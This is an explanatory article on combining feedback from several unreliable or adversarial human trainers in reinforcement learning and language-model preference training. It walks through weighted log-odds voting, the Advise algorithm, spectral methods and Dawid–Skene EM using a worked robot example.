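# Combining feedback from several unreliable trainers while estimating how far each can be trusted

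## What is the problem of learning from several unreliable trainers?

Many AI systems learn partly from human judgements. People watch a robot or a game-playing program and mark its moves right or wrong, or they read two answers from a language model and pick the better one. Researchers call these people annotators, workers, teachers, experts or labellers. Here, "trainer" means any of them. A trainer's reliability is how closely their feedback matches the correct answer.

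Some trainers are more reliable than others, and the system usually starts with no information about which. Some are experts, some are not, some rush through the work to collect their pay, and a few may want the training to fail. The system has to estimate both the correct judgements and how far each trainer can be trusted from the same set of answers.

### Reinforcement learning and two kinds of feedback

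Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The learner, or agent, is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number measuring how well it is doing. For a robot that clears cups from a table into a sink, the state is the position of its arm and of the cups, and the actions are moves such as turning, gripping and letting go. The reward might be ten points for each cup in the sink, with a large penalty for a broken one. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. Training changes the policy to collect as much reward as possible over the long run.

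Many methods do this by estimating action values. The value of an action in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. Gripping a cup earns the robot no reward in itself, but it has a high action value because it often leads to the robot putting the cup in the sink, which does earn a reward.

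Agents often learn poorly from reward alone. Guo, Norman and Gerding note in *MTIRL* (2022) that reward may arrive only at the end of a task or in a few particular states, which leaves the agent with little guidance along the way. For other tasks, nobody can write down a good reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), give the example of cleaning a table, where a simple formula that roughly describes the task may reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Human feedback can help in both situations.

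The simplest form of feedback is a label, "right" or "wrong", on the action the agent has just taken. Some early systems turned these labels into reward, +1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong", although it is hard to say how much reward a label is worth. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues instead used the label as evidence about which action is best in that state. They described a trainer by the likelihood L that the trainer gives any feedback after an action, and the consistency level C, which is the probability that a label agrees with the best policy. C is the simplest measure of reliability. At C = 1 every label is correct, and at C = 0.5 the labels are no more informative than coin tosses.

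In a preference comparison, the trainer sees two behaviours or two texts and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips. A contractor could choose either clip, call them equal or decline to compare them, and took three to five seconds per pair on average. The researchers used the answers to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour, and the agent learned to increase its score. They asked for comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

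The step from answers to scores relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is a close relative of the Elo ratings of chess players. If the reward model R gives clips A and B the scores R(A) and R(B), the probability that a trainer prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))].

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Fitting the reward model means adjusting R to make the answers people gave as probable as possible.

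The unmodified formula makes a correct answer almost certain when the difference in score is large, but people sometimes press the wrong button even then. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, so the model never predicts a preference with more than 95% confidence. But they assumed the same 10% for everybody, so a contractor who never looked at the clips would have counted for as much as the most careful one. On most of their Atari games, human feedback did about as well as simulated feedback or slightly worse, and often only matched simulated feedback that had 40% fewer labels. They suggested inconsistency between contractors as one reason.

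### Why use several trainers?

Learning from one excellent trainer with unlimited time would be simpler, but such people are scarce and their time is expensive. Even for Atari games, which almost anyone can judge, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) points to healthcare and robotics, where few people are competent to judge and errors carry high risk. Relying on one trainer is also risky because, as Guo and colleagues observe, wrong feedback in one critical state can stop the agent from getting any further. They give medical treatment and investment as examples of fields where no single person knows enough.

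Having many trainers eases the shortage of feedback but creates other problems. Cobot, a software agent in the text-based chat world LambdaMOO, learned in 2000 from any users who chose to reward or punish it. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues logged 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users over five months, or about one for every twenty of the 63,123 actions Cobot took on its own initiative. A few users gave a disproportionate share of the feedback. People wanted different things, grew bored with actions they had once liked, and sometimes punished Cobot for a reply unrelated to the behaviour it was learning. To handle the conflicting preferences, Isbell and colleagues learned separate values for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. This suits a chat companion, which can please different people in different ways, but it does not help when trainers disagree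 about a question that has one correct answer.

Trainers still disagree after they have been selected and instructed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers who had passed a screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time on which output was better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured how often hired labellers agreed with the researchers. Agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. Random answers would have scored 50%. In the earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with their hired labellers on only 38% of sentiment items and 46% of summaries, where guessing would have given 25%. Some disagreement involves no mistake, because two texts of nearly equal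 quality have no clear winner. The percentages do not separate these cases from those caused by carelessness or lack of skill.

### Five people judge a robot

Suppose five people watch the cup-clearing robot make the same six moves, and each labels every move "right" or "wrong".

| | Grips a cup | Turns away from the sink | Turns towards the sink | Drops the cup | Swings its arm at the glasses | Lowers a cup into the sink |
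|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Ruth | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Ned | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Carla | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| Ivo | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Sara | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | right |
| Majority | right | wrong | right | right | right | right |

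Ruth is reliable. She makes occasional mistakes, but none on these six moves. Ned is a noisy trainer who tries to answer correctly but makes errors that follow no pattern. Carla is careless and presses "right" every time without looking. She and Ned both score three out of six, but her score depends on how many of the robot's moves are good.

Ivo's answers are consistently reversed, so his C is close to zero. He may want the training to fail, or he may have mixed up the two buttons; the answers look the same either way. Sara tells the truth until the robot puts the glasses at risk, and then she lies. Both count as adversarial trainers because their feedback works against the goal, whatever their motives.

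Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues argue in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) that a single notion of "noise" does not cover these people. A system should trust an imperfect trainer who is more often right than wrong, give little weight to one whose answers carry no information, and reverse the answers of one who is reliably wrong. These rules help little against Sara. With five correct answers out of six, she looks like the second-best trainer in the group, and an average hides the one lie that matters. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) estimated one C per trainer, averaged over states, and left the trainer who becomes unreliable "only in certain situations" to future work.

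### Majority voting and the circular problem

Majority voting, the obvious way to combine the five trainers' feedback, assumes that all trainers are equally good. In the table, the vote is correct on four moves and wrong on two, the dropped cup and the swing at the glasses, which are the two a householder would most like the robot to unlearn. Ruth alone would have been correct on all six. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) give the standard counterexample to majority voting in *Learning From Crowds*, where a single expert is outvoted by novices who all make the same mistake.

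Voting helps when most trainers are better than chance and make their mistakes independently. With three independent trainers at C = 0.7, the majority is correct about 78% of the time. If all three have C = 0.4, the majority is correct about 35% of the time, less often than any one of them, because voting makes the group's more likely answer even more likely, whether it is right or wrong.

Independent errors are a strong assumption for real people. In the summarisation work, taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers had always been correct and the labellers' errors independent, the same calculation would predict about 81%. The researchers were certainly not always correct, but some of the gap probably also arose because the labellers found the same summaries difficult to judge. Raykar and colleagues give the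 example that nearly every radiologist spots an advanced cancer, so their labels tend to agree on easy cases.

Voting also discards the margin. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) object that common methods for training language models treat a 3-to-2 split the same as a unanimous 5-to-0 vote. Five of the six votes on the robot were 3 to 2.

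If a system knew the correct answers, it could work out which trainers were better and give them more weight. In the table, just reversing Ivo's answers would correct both of the majority's mistakes. But a real system doesn't have the top row of the table, which lists the correct answers. Those answers are latent, meaning that the system never observes them and has to infer them.

Scoring each trainer against the majority is a poor substitute for that row. Carla and Sara would get five out of six, Ruth four, Ned three and Ivo two. Carla, who never looked at the robot, would tie for first place, ahead of the only person who got everything right. If the system then gave Carla more weight and voted again, its confidence would rise without its answers becoming more accurate.

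Judging the trainers requires the correct answers, but finding the correct answers requires knowing which trainers to trust. Raykar and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg problem". For some questions, we can pay for a test to find the correct answer. A biopsy usually shows whether a suspicious spot on a scan is cancer, but biopsies are expensive, invasive and potentially dangerous, so diagnostic software often learns from the opinions of several radiologists instead. For other questions, such as which of two summaries reads better, no such test exists.

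### Origins

Statisticians first met this circular problem in medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate from patient records when the patient's true response is unknown. In 1995, Padhraic Smyth and colleagues faced the same problem with labels for volcanoes in satellite images of Venus. Services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk later made the problem common, because researchers could buy labels cheaply from thousands of strangers.

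Interactive reinforcement learning, in which people give feedback while the agent learns, developed largely separately from this work. Griffith and colleagues' 2013 method assumed one trainer with a known C. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) extended it to several trainers of unknown consistency, and Yamagata and colleagues followed in 2021. Researchers applied preference comparisons to Atari games and simulated robots in 2017, and to language models by 2019. In 2026, Huang and colleagues applied a Dawid–Skene-type model to language-model preferences, and Hosseini and colleagues trained simulated robots on comparisons from trainers whose weights could become negative.

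## How should feedback be combined if each trainer's reliability is known?

Suppose the system is told each trainer's true reliability, C, which removes half of the circular problem. It still has to combine conflicting answers into one judgement, and majority voting ignores C. The rule that does use C is older than any attempt to train AI systems on human feedback.

### From probabilities to weights

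If a robot is equally likely to have been right or wrong to grip a cup, the odds on "right" start at 1 to 1. A trainer who is correct with probability C = 0.9 then says "right". This answer is nine times as likely if the move was right (0.9) as if it was wrong (0.1), so by Bayes' rule the odds become 9 to 1. In general, a vote for "right" multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), and a vote for "wrong" divides them by the same number.

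With several trainers, the system multiplies their factors. This step requires conditional independence, meaning that once the correct answer is fixed, a mistake by one trainer does not change the probability of a mistake by another. Such trainers can still agree most of the time, because their answers all depend on the same correct answer.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

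log-odds of "right" = log(prior odds) + Σ ± log(Cᵢ / (1 − Cᵢ)),

with a plus for each trainer i who says "right" and a minus for each who says "wrong". Every vote therefore has the weight log(C/(1 − C)).

| C | Factor C/(1 − C) | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | −1.39 |

If a trainer with C = 0.9 says "right" and two with C = 0.6 say "wrong", the odds are 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1 for "right". That is a probability of 0.80, even though the majority said "wrong". If a fourth trainer with C = 0.2 also says "wrong", the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, because this trainer is wrong four times out of five and the vote is therefore evidence for "right". A system that mistakenly used C = 0.8 for this trainer would divide the odds by four instead of multiplying them by four, and they would fall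 to 1 to 1.

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, stated the rule as a theorem. If the votes are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, no other way of combining the votes is correct more often. They gave the example of a committee with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Its best member alone is correct 90% of the time, a simple majority 87.7% and the weighted vote 92.7%. Under the weighted vote, the two best members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. Engineers already knew the mathematics from pattern recognition. Economists usually credit Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, for *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982).

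A trainer's weight depends only on that trainer's own C, so the system can set it once, whoever else is in the group. But the trainer's influence also depends on the others' weights. With reliabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the most reliable trainer outweighs the other two together and always decides the result. If the weakest trainer's reliability were 0.65 instead of 0.55, the same formula would become a simple majority vote. It is also a majority vote whenever all trainers are equally reliable and better than chance.

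The accuracy at which a trainer's weight is zero falls as the number of possible answers grows. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) combined the answers of nine small language models using the weight log(mC/(1 − C)), where C is the probability of a correct answer and m is the number of wrong options, assuming errors fall evenly among them. A trainer who is correct 40% of the time therefore gets a positive weight on a four-option question, where chance is 25%, but a negative weight on a yes-or-no question, where chance is 50%.

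### Adding trust scores instead

A more intuitive method is to add up the reliabilities themselves. In the weighted vote that Guo and colleagues describe, the probability of "right" is the total reliability of the trainers who said "right" divided by the total reliability of everyone who answered. For the three trainers above, this gives 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6), or 43%, where Bayes' rule gives 80%. Adding the fourth trainer, with C = 0.2, lowers the weighted vote's figure to 39% but raises the Bayes' rule figure to 94%. Because reliabilities are never negative, a vote can never count against the answer the trainer gave. A trainer at C = 0.5 still gets more than half the weight of one at C = 0.9.

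Subtracting 0.5 from each score C gives the weights the correct sign. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, point out that C − 0.5 is roughly proportional to the log-odds when C is close to 0.5. At higher C, the log-odds grow faster than C − 0.5. Suppose one trainer with C = 0.99 says "right" and five with C = 0.6 say "wrong". The C − 0.5 weights total 0.49 for "right" and 0.50 for "wrong", so "wrong" wins, although the true odds are about 13 to 1 for "right". Even so, Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that, with known reliabilities, the simpler weights never raise the error rate by more than 1/16.

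How much the choice of method matters in practice depends on how much the trainers differ in reliability. Guo and colleagues simulated 50 trainers and 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each trainer answered about a tenth of the questions, and the system estimated trust as it went along. When the standard deviation of the trainers' reliabilities was above 0.2, multiplying probabilities was more accurate on average than adding trust. When all trainers were equally reliable, with C below 0.75, voting slightly outperformed even Guo and colleagues' own method, which blends multiplying probabilities with adding trust.

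Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, made the comparison on real answers, with AI models as judges instead of people. The judges chose the better of two texts. Li estimated their accuracy on half of the items and tested the combined verdicts on the rest. With 38 judges on one benchmark, adding accuracies gave 70.7% correct verdicts, hardly better than the plain majority's 70.4%, while adding log-odds gave 73.9%. With 104 judges on an easier benchmark, adding accuracies gave 91.0%, the plain majority 90.2%, and adding log-odds 93.6%.

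### Advise: feedback as a label on the action

Griffith and colleagues brought this reasoning into reinforcement learning with Advise, an algorithm that uses labels as evidence about the best action. A 2026 survey, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, still classifies Advise as guidance for the policy rather than as reward.

For every action a in every state s, the agent keeps a count Δ(s,a), the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. One of each cancel out, so the agent needs only the difference. If any number of actions in a state may be good, the probability that a is good is

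C^Δ(s,a) / [C^Δ(s,a) + (1 − C)^Δ(s,a)].

This is the log-odds rule for one trainer who votes repeatedly. At C = 0.8, three "right" labels and one "wrong" give Δ = 2, so the odds in favor of "right" are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1.

Griffith and colleagues went on to assume that the trainer has just one best action in mind for each state. Praise for one action then counts against all the others, and the policy implied by the feedback is

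π_F(s,a) ∝ C^Δ(s,a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s,j) over all other actions j).

The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the robot can grip, turn or let go, and a trainer with C = 0.8 has called gripping "right" once and turning "wrong" once. The formula gives 4 for gripping, 0.25 for turning and 1 for letting go, or 76%, 5% and 19% after rescaling. Letting go has no labels, but its share falls from a third to 19% because the trainer approved of gripping.

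Meanwhile the agent is learning from reward and has a policy of its own, π_R. Advise multiplies the two:

π(s,a) ∝ π_R(s,a) × π_F(s,a).

If the robot's own experience suggests 20% for gripping, 50% for turning and 30% for letting go, the combined policy is about 65%, 10% and 24%. Multiplying the probabilities again applies Bayes' rule for independent sources, with the agent's experience as one more source.

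A reviewer objected that this gives both sources equal weight even when one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that the two distributions already reflect their own uncertainty, because when C is near 0.5, π_F is almost flat and multiplying by it barely changes the agent's policy. This holds only if the agent's policy also reflects the right amount of uncertainty. Theirs came from Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution over each action value. Those distributions narrowed too quickly, so they had to adjust the agent's exploration by hand.

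### Tests with simulated trainers and with people

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on two small games, Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 grid and Frogger on a 4 × 4 grid. A person marked the best action in every state beforehand, and a program then used these marks to give feedback with the frequency L and consistency C chosen for each experiment. They compared Advise with three methods that first convert feedback into reward. Each score below is an average over 500 runs of 300 games each, on a scale where 0 is the agent without a trainer and 1 is the maximum possible reward.

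With a correct label after every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best competitor scored 0.58 and 0.16. When every action was labelled but only 55% of labels were correct, Advise did about as well as learning without a trainer (−0.01 and 0.02), while one competitor fell to −2.87 in Pac-Man. With half of the actions labelled and 80% of labels correct, Advise scored higher than the best competitor in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25).

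The comparison favoured Advise in one respect, because it received the true C each time, whereas the researchers tuned the other methods only for perfect feedback. A further test suggests why one setting could not suit every level of reliability. In Pac-Man, a reward of 1,000 per label sped up learning when 80% of labels were correct and badly slowed it when 55% were. Anyone using those methods therefore also has to account for the trainer's reliability, but the methods have no parameter that represents it.

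In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues replaced the program with 26 volunteers. The volunteers all judged the same moves, watching five-minute videos of Pac-Man games and pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers then trained agents on each person's labels separately, assuming C = 0.7 for everyone and using the version of the formula that allows several good actions. They measured the average score over 1,000 games of learning.

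| Source of the labels | First test board | Second test board |
|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

Cederborg and colleagues had expected people to do worse than the simulated trainer. But the simulated trainer knew only one winning strategy and marked moves from other winning strategies as bad, whereas people recognised several ways to win. The result is therefore partly due to the simulated trainer's limitations, though people's labels also clearly beat having no labels.

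The volunteers gave no answer for about 30% of moves. Counting silence as approval improved learning, even for people who had been told that silence meant disapproval. This may be true only for these videos, which showed better-than-random play, so labeling every move good also worked better than labeling every move bad. Because each agent learned from one person, the experiment supports using imperfect human labels but did not test how to combine them. It also did not test whether 0.7 was any volunteer's actual reliability.

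### What the rule takes for granted

Using a single C per trainer assumes that the trainer is equally reliable on every item, whichever answer is correct. Carla breaks this assumption because she presses "right" every time. If 80% of the robot's moves are good, her measured C is 0.8 and her vote multiplies the odds that a move is good by four, although it carries no information. Sara also breaks the assumption, because she lies only when the glasses are at risk.

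Even one trainer's errors may not be independent. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a person who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again. If someone with C = 0.8 holds a mistaken belief and repeats it three times, Advise computes odds of 64 to 1 that the belief is right, although the repetitions add no evidence and the odds should stay at 4 to 1. Advise overstates the odds in the same way when different trainers' errors have a common source.

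When trainers' judgments are not independent, agreement can even be evidence that they are wrong. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, perhaps because an opponent has bribed or deceived that person, but nobody knows which. The other two are correct independently, each with probability 0.9, say. A unanimous vote must then be wrong. Following the majority succeeds 81% of the time, and choosing the opposite answer whenever the vote is unanimous raises this to 82%. No weighted vote can reproduce that rule.

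*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) notes that the Bayesian log-odds vote is perfectly calibrated when the model's assumptions hold, so verdicts given 80% probability are correct 80% of the time. On Li's 38-judge benchmark, this method chose the better text more often than adding accuracies did, but it was far too confident. Its log-loss, a penalty that grows steeply for confident mistakes, was 1.23, against 0.56 for adding accuracies. Keeping only the three most accurate judges raised correct verdicts from 73.9% to 80.3%. Discarding judges could not have helped if their errors had been independent and their accuracies exactly known. Related models tend to make the same mistakes, and the formula counts each repetition as new evidence.

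The remaining assumption is that C is known in advance. Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with wrong values of C when the true value was 0.8. Assuming 0.55 wasted most of the feedback. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, though they warn that overestimates can lead to a poor policy when feedback is rare. They did not test a value on the wrong side of 0.5, the mistake that turned 16 to 1 odds into even odds in the example above. Yamagata and colleagues, who later extended Advise to many trainers, found that a wrong fixed value could do severe damage.

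One way to estimate C is to ask each trainer some questions with known answers, but a short test gives a poor estimate. Three correct answers out of three, for example, give C = 1, which makes the weight infinite. Berend and Kontorovich simulated groups of five experts whose reliabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 1. Using the observed share of correct answers in the log-odds formula did worse than the crude C − 0.5 weights until each expert had answered about 60 test questions. A third method, which adds one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary error to every record, beat both throughout. With this method, three correct answers out of three give a factor of 4.

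## How can reliability be inferred when nobody knows the right answers?

Even without test questions, a system can count how often its trainers agree with each other. If their errors are independent, the agreement rates among three trainers are enough to work out how reliable each one is, except for one ambiguity that more counting can't resolve.

### What agreement reveals

If "right" is coded as +1 and "wrong" as −1, a trainer's answer is the correct answer multiplied by +1 when the trainer is correct and by −1 when the trainer is mistaken. The average of this multiplier, a, is C − (1 − C) = 2C − 1, where C is the probability that the trainer is correct. A perfect trainer has a = 1, one who guesses at random has a = 0, and one who is always wrong has a = −1.

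If we multiply two trainers' answers to the same question, the correct answer appears twice in the product and drops out, because (+1)² and (−1)² both equal 1. This leaves the product of the two multipliers, which averages a₁ × a₂ if the trainers' errors are independent. The system can measure this average without knowing any correct answers, because the product is +1 when the trainers agree and −1 when they disagree.

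Take three trainers with C = 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so that a = 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The first two agree on 74% of questions, which gives an average product of 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. The first and third agree on 58%, giving 0.16, and the second and third on 56%, giving 0.12. From these three numbers the system can isolate the first trainer:

a₁² = (a₁a₂ × a₁a₃) / a₂a₃ = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64.

So a₁ = 0.8 and C = 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.16 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.2 for the other two. The method fails with only two trainers, because a product of 0.48 could come from 0.8 × 0.6 or from 0.96 × 0.5.

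Real agreement rates come from a limited number of questions. With 100 shared questions, each average product has a standard error of about 0.1, so the 0.12 in the denominator could easily come out as 0.02. The formula would then give a₁² = 3.84, although a₁² cannot exceed 1. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 10,000 questions. Near-random trainers cause most of these errors in the result, because their products are small, so a small error in the denominator changes the result greatly.

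### The sign ambiguity

Since a₁² = 0.64, a₁ can be either 0.8 or −0.8. If a₁ = −0.8, the same divisions give a₂ = −0.6 and a₃ = −0.2, and the three trainers have C = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Every pair still agrees as often as before. The negative solution reverses every answer the system would infer to be correct, but both solutions predict the same answers from the trainers. Asking more questions gives more precise estimates of the sizes of the a's but doesn't determine their common sign.

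The trainers' answers do show which trainers tend to agree. If the third trainer had C = 0.1 instead of 0.6, the other two would disagree with that trainer most of the time. The system could then tell that one trainer was opposed to the other two, but not which side was right.

The trainers' answers alone can't show whether they should be read as given or reversed. A few questions with verified answers can settle this, but the usual approach is to assume that most trainers are better than chance. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) rely on this assumption in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, where they start their estimates from the majority vote. They argue that a reversed result is likely only when more than half of the labels are wrong, and that such labels would be uninformative anyway. But labels that are 80% wrong are as informative as labels that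 are 80% right, provided that some verified answers show they should be reversed.

### Using every pair at once

With more than three trainers, there are many possible trios, and each gives a slightly different estimate. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) uses all pairs of trainers together. Its "trainers" are classifiers, programs that sort items into classes, but the mathematics is the same for people.

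They replace the average product with the covariance, which means subtracting each trainer's own average answer before multiplying. This deals with Carla, whose constant "right" could pass for a C of 0.8 in the previous section. Once the system subtracts her average, nothing remains of her answers, and her covariance with everybody is zero. In general, the covariance of trainers i and j is

(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − b²),

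where b is the share of items whose correct answer is "right" minus the share whose correct answer is "wrong". The symbol π stands for balanced accuracy, the average of a trainer's accuracy on good moves and on bad ones. Carla's is (100% + 0%)/2, or 50%.

Parisi and colleagues arrange the covariances in a square table with one row and one column per trainer. Apart from the diagonal, which holds each trainer's covariance with themselves, every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. That list is the table's leading eigenvector, which a standard routine can compute once the diagonal has been filled in with suitable estimates. Its entries are proportional to 2π − 1. The sign is again ambiguous, because reversing the sign of the whole list leaves the table unchanged. They resolve this by assuming that most trainers are better than random.

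Their spectral meta-learner uses the entries as voting weights. It multiplies each trainer's +1 or −1 by that trainer's entry, adds the results, and takes the sign of the total. Trainers who oppose the majority get negative weights. When each trainer is equally accurate on good and bad moves, these weights are proportional to the C − 0.5 weights of the previous section, so they also undervalue an outstanding trainer. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do poorly when one classifier is much better than the rest.

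In their simulations, 100 independent classifiers with balanced accuracies between 0.3 and 0.8 each judged 600 items. The most accurate classifier received the largest weight in at least 80% of runs and one of the five largest in more than 99%. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) tested the weights on simulated people comparing clips of a walking robot. It used 100 random crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 people), with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. The spectral labels had fewer errors than the majority vote in about 90% of crowds, but usually by no more than four percentage points, and the gain was largest where error rates varied most within the crowd. Everybody had to answer every question, whereas on a real crowdsourcing platform most pairs of workers share few items or none. Parisi and colleagues suggest that other ways of fitting the table may suit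 such sparse data better.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene's 1979 model describes each trainer with a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each answer the trainer may report for each possible correct answer. With two possible answers, the matrix has two free numbers, the probabilities that the trainer says "right" about a good move and about a bad one. Carla's are 1 and 1, and Ivo's are close to 0 and 1. The matrix can cover any number of answers, so the model can represent a trainer who confuses two species of shark but never mistakes a shark for a bird.

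Like the weighted vote, the model assumes conditional independence. It also assumes that each trainer's matrix is the same for every item, however hard.

Expectation-maximisation (EM) avoids the circular problem by starting from a rough guess at the answers. It then alternates between filling in the matrices by counting and using them to re-estimate the answers with Bayes' rule. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for both steps, which amount to the following.

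In the E-step, the system computes for each item the probability q(k) that the correct answer is k:

q(k) ∝ p(k) × the product, over all trainers who judged the item, of P(the trainer's answer | k).

Here p(k) is the estimated share of all items whose correct answer is k. This is the Bayesian vote of the previous section, except that a trainer's "right" can now count for more or less than the same trainer's "wrong".

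In the M-step, the system re-estimates each trainer's matrix by counting, with each item counted in proportion to its probability:

P(trainer says l | k) = (sum of q(k) over the items where the trainer said l) / (sum of q(k) over all items the trainer judged).

The new p(k) is the average of q(k) over all items. Then the E-step begins again with the new numbers.

### One round by hand

Without the correct answers, the votes of the five people who judged the cup-clearing robot still give a natural first guess at the probability that each move was good, namely the share of "right" votes it received. That share is 0.6 for gripping, 0.4 for turning away, 0.8 for turning towards the sink, and 0.6 for each of the other three moves. The shares add up to 3.6 expected good moves, leaving 2.4 expected bad ones.

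Ruth said "right" about gripping, turning towards the sink and lowering the cup. Those three moves account for 2.0 of the 3.6 expected good moves, so the M-step puts her probability of saying "right" about a good move at 2.0/3.6, or 0.56. They account for 1.0 of the 2.4 expected bad moves, so the other probability is 1.0/2.4, or 0.42. A "right" from Ruth therefore multiplies the odds that a move is good by 0.56/0.42, or 1.33. The same arithmetic for the others gives:

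| | Says "right" about a good move | Says "right" about a bad move | Factor for a "right" | Factor for a "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.56 | 0.42 | 1.33 | 0.76 |
| Ned | 0.39 | 0.25 | 1.56 | 0.81 |
| Carla | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none given |
| Ivo | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 1.33 |
| Sara | 0.72 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.67 |

Carla's vote already has no effect, and Ivo's "right" counts slightly against a move. For the swing at the glasses, the E-step starts with odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, that the move was right. It multiplies these odds by 0.76 for Ruth's "wrong", 0.81 for Ned's "wrong", 1 for Carla's vote, 0.76 for Ivo's "right" and 1.24 for Sara's "right". This gives odds of about 0.9, or a probability of 0.47.

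| | Grips a cup | Turns away | Turns towards | Drops the cup | Swings at the glasses | Lowers a cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (hidden) | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Share of "right" votes | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "right" after one round | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The first round corrects both of the majority's mistakes, but only by a narrow margin. By the fourth round, the probability that the swing was a good move is below 1%. The final estimates are that Ruth is always right, Ivo always gives the opposite of the right answer, Ned and Carla are uninformative, and Sara is wrong about one in three bad moves.

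The example makes the method look better than it is. The method fits eleven numbers to thirty answers, and it succeeds because Ivo's answers happen to be the exact reverse of Ruth's, which pulls the estimates towards those two people. Two trainers who had copied from each other could have the same effect.

### Where EM gets stuck

Suppose the system initially treats the majority's verdicts as certain instead of using vote shares. Turning away then counts as the only bad move, and Sara called it "wrong", so the M-step estimates that she never says "right" about a bad move. EM therefore treats her "right" about the swing as proof that the swing was good. No later round can undo this, because EM multiplies by the estimated probability of zero each time. It keeps the majority's verdicts on all six moves, even though the observed answers are about 200 times as probable under the solution it missed.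 Wullschleger and colleagues avoid such zeros in yes-or-no tasks by capping the majority's initial confidence at 95%. With that cap, the robot example reaches the correct answers after a few more rounds.

EM never makes the observed answers less probable from one round to the next, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that it guarantees only a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve but that may be worse than a distant one. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) adds that it is hard to say in general how good EM's solution is. The starting point also determines which trainers EM judges to be right. If the robot example began with reversed vote shares, it would end with Ruth always wrong and Ivo always right, and the fit would be just as good.

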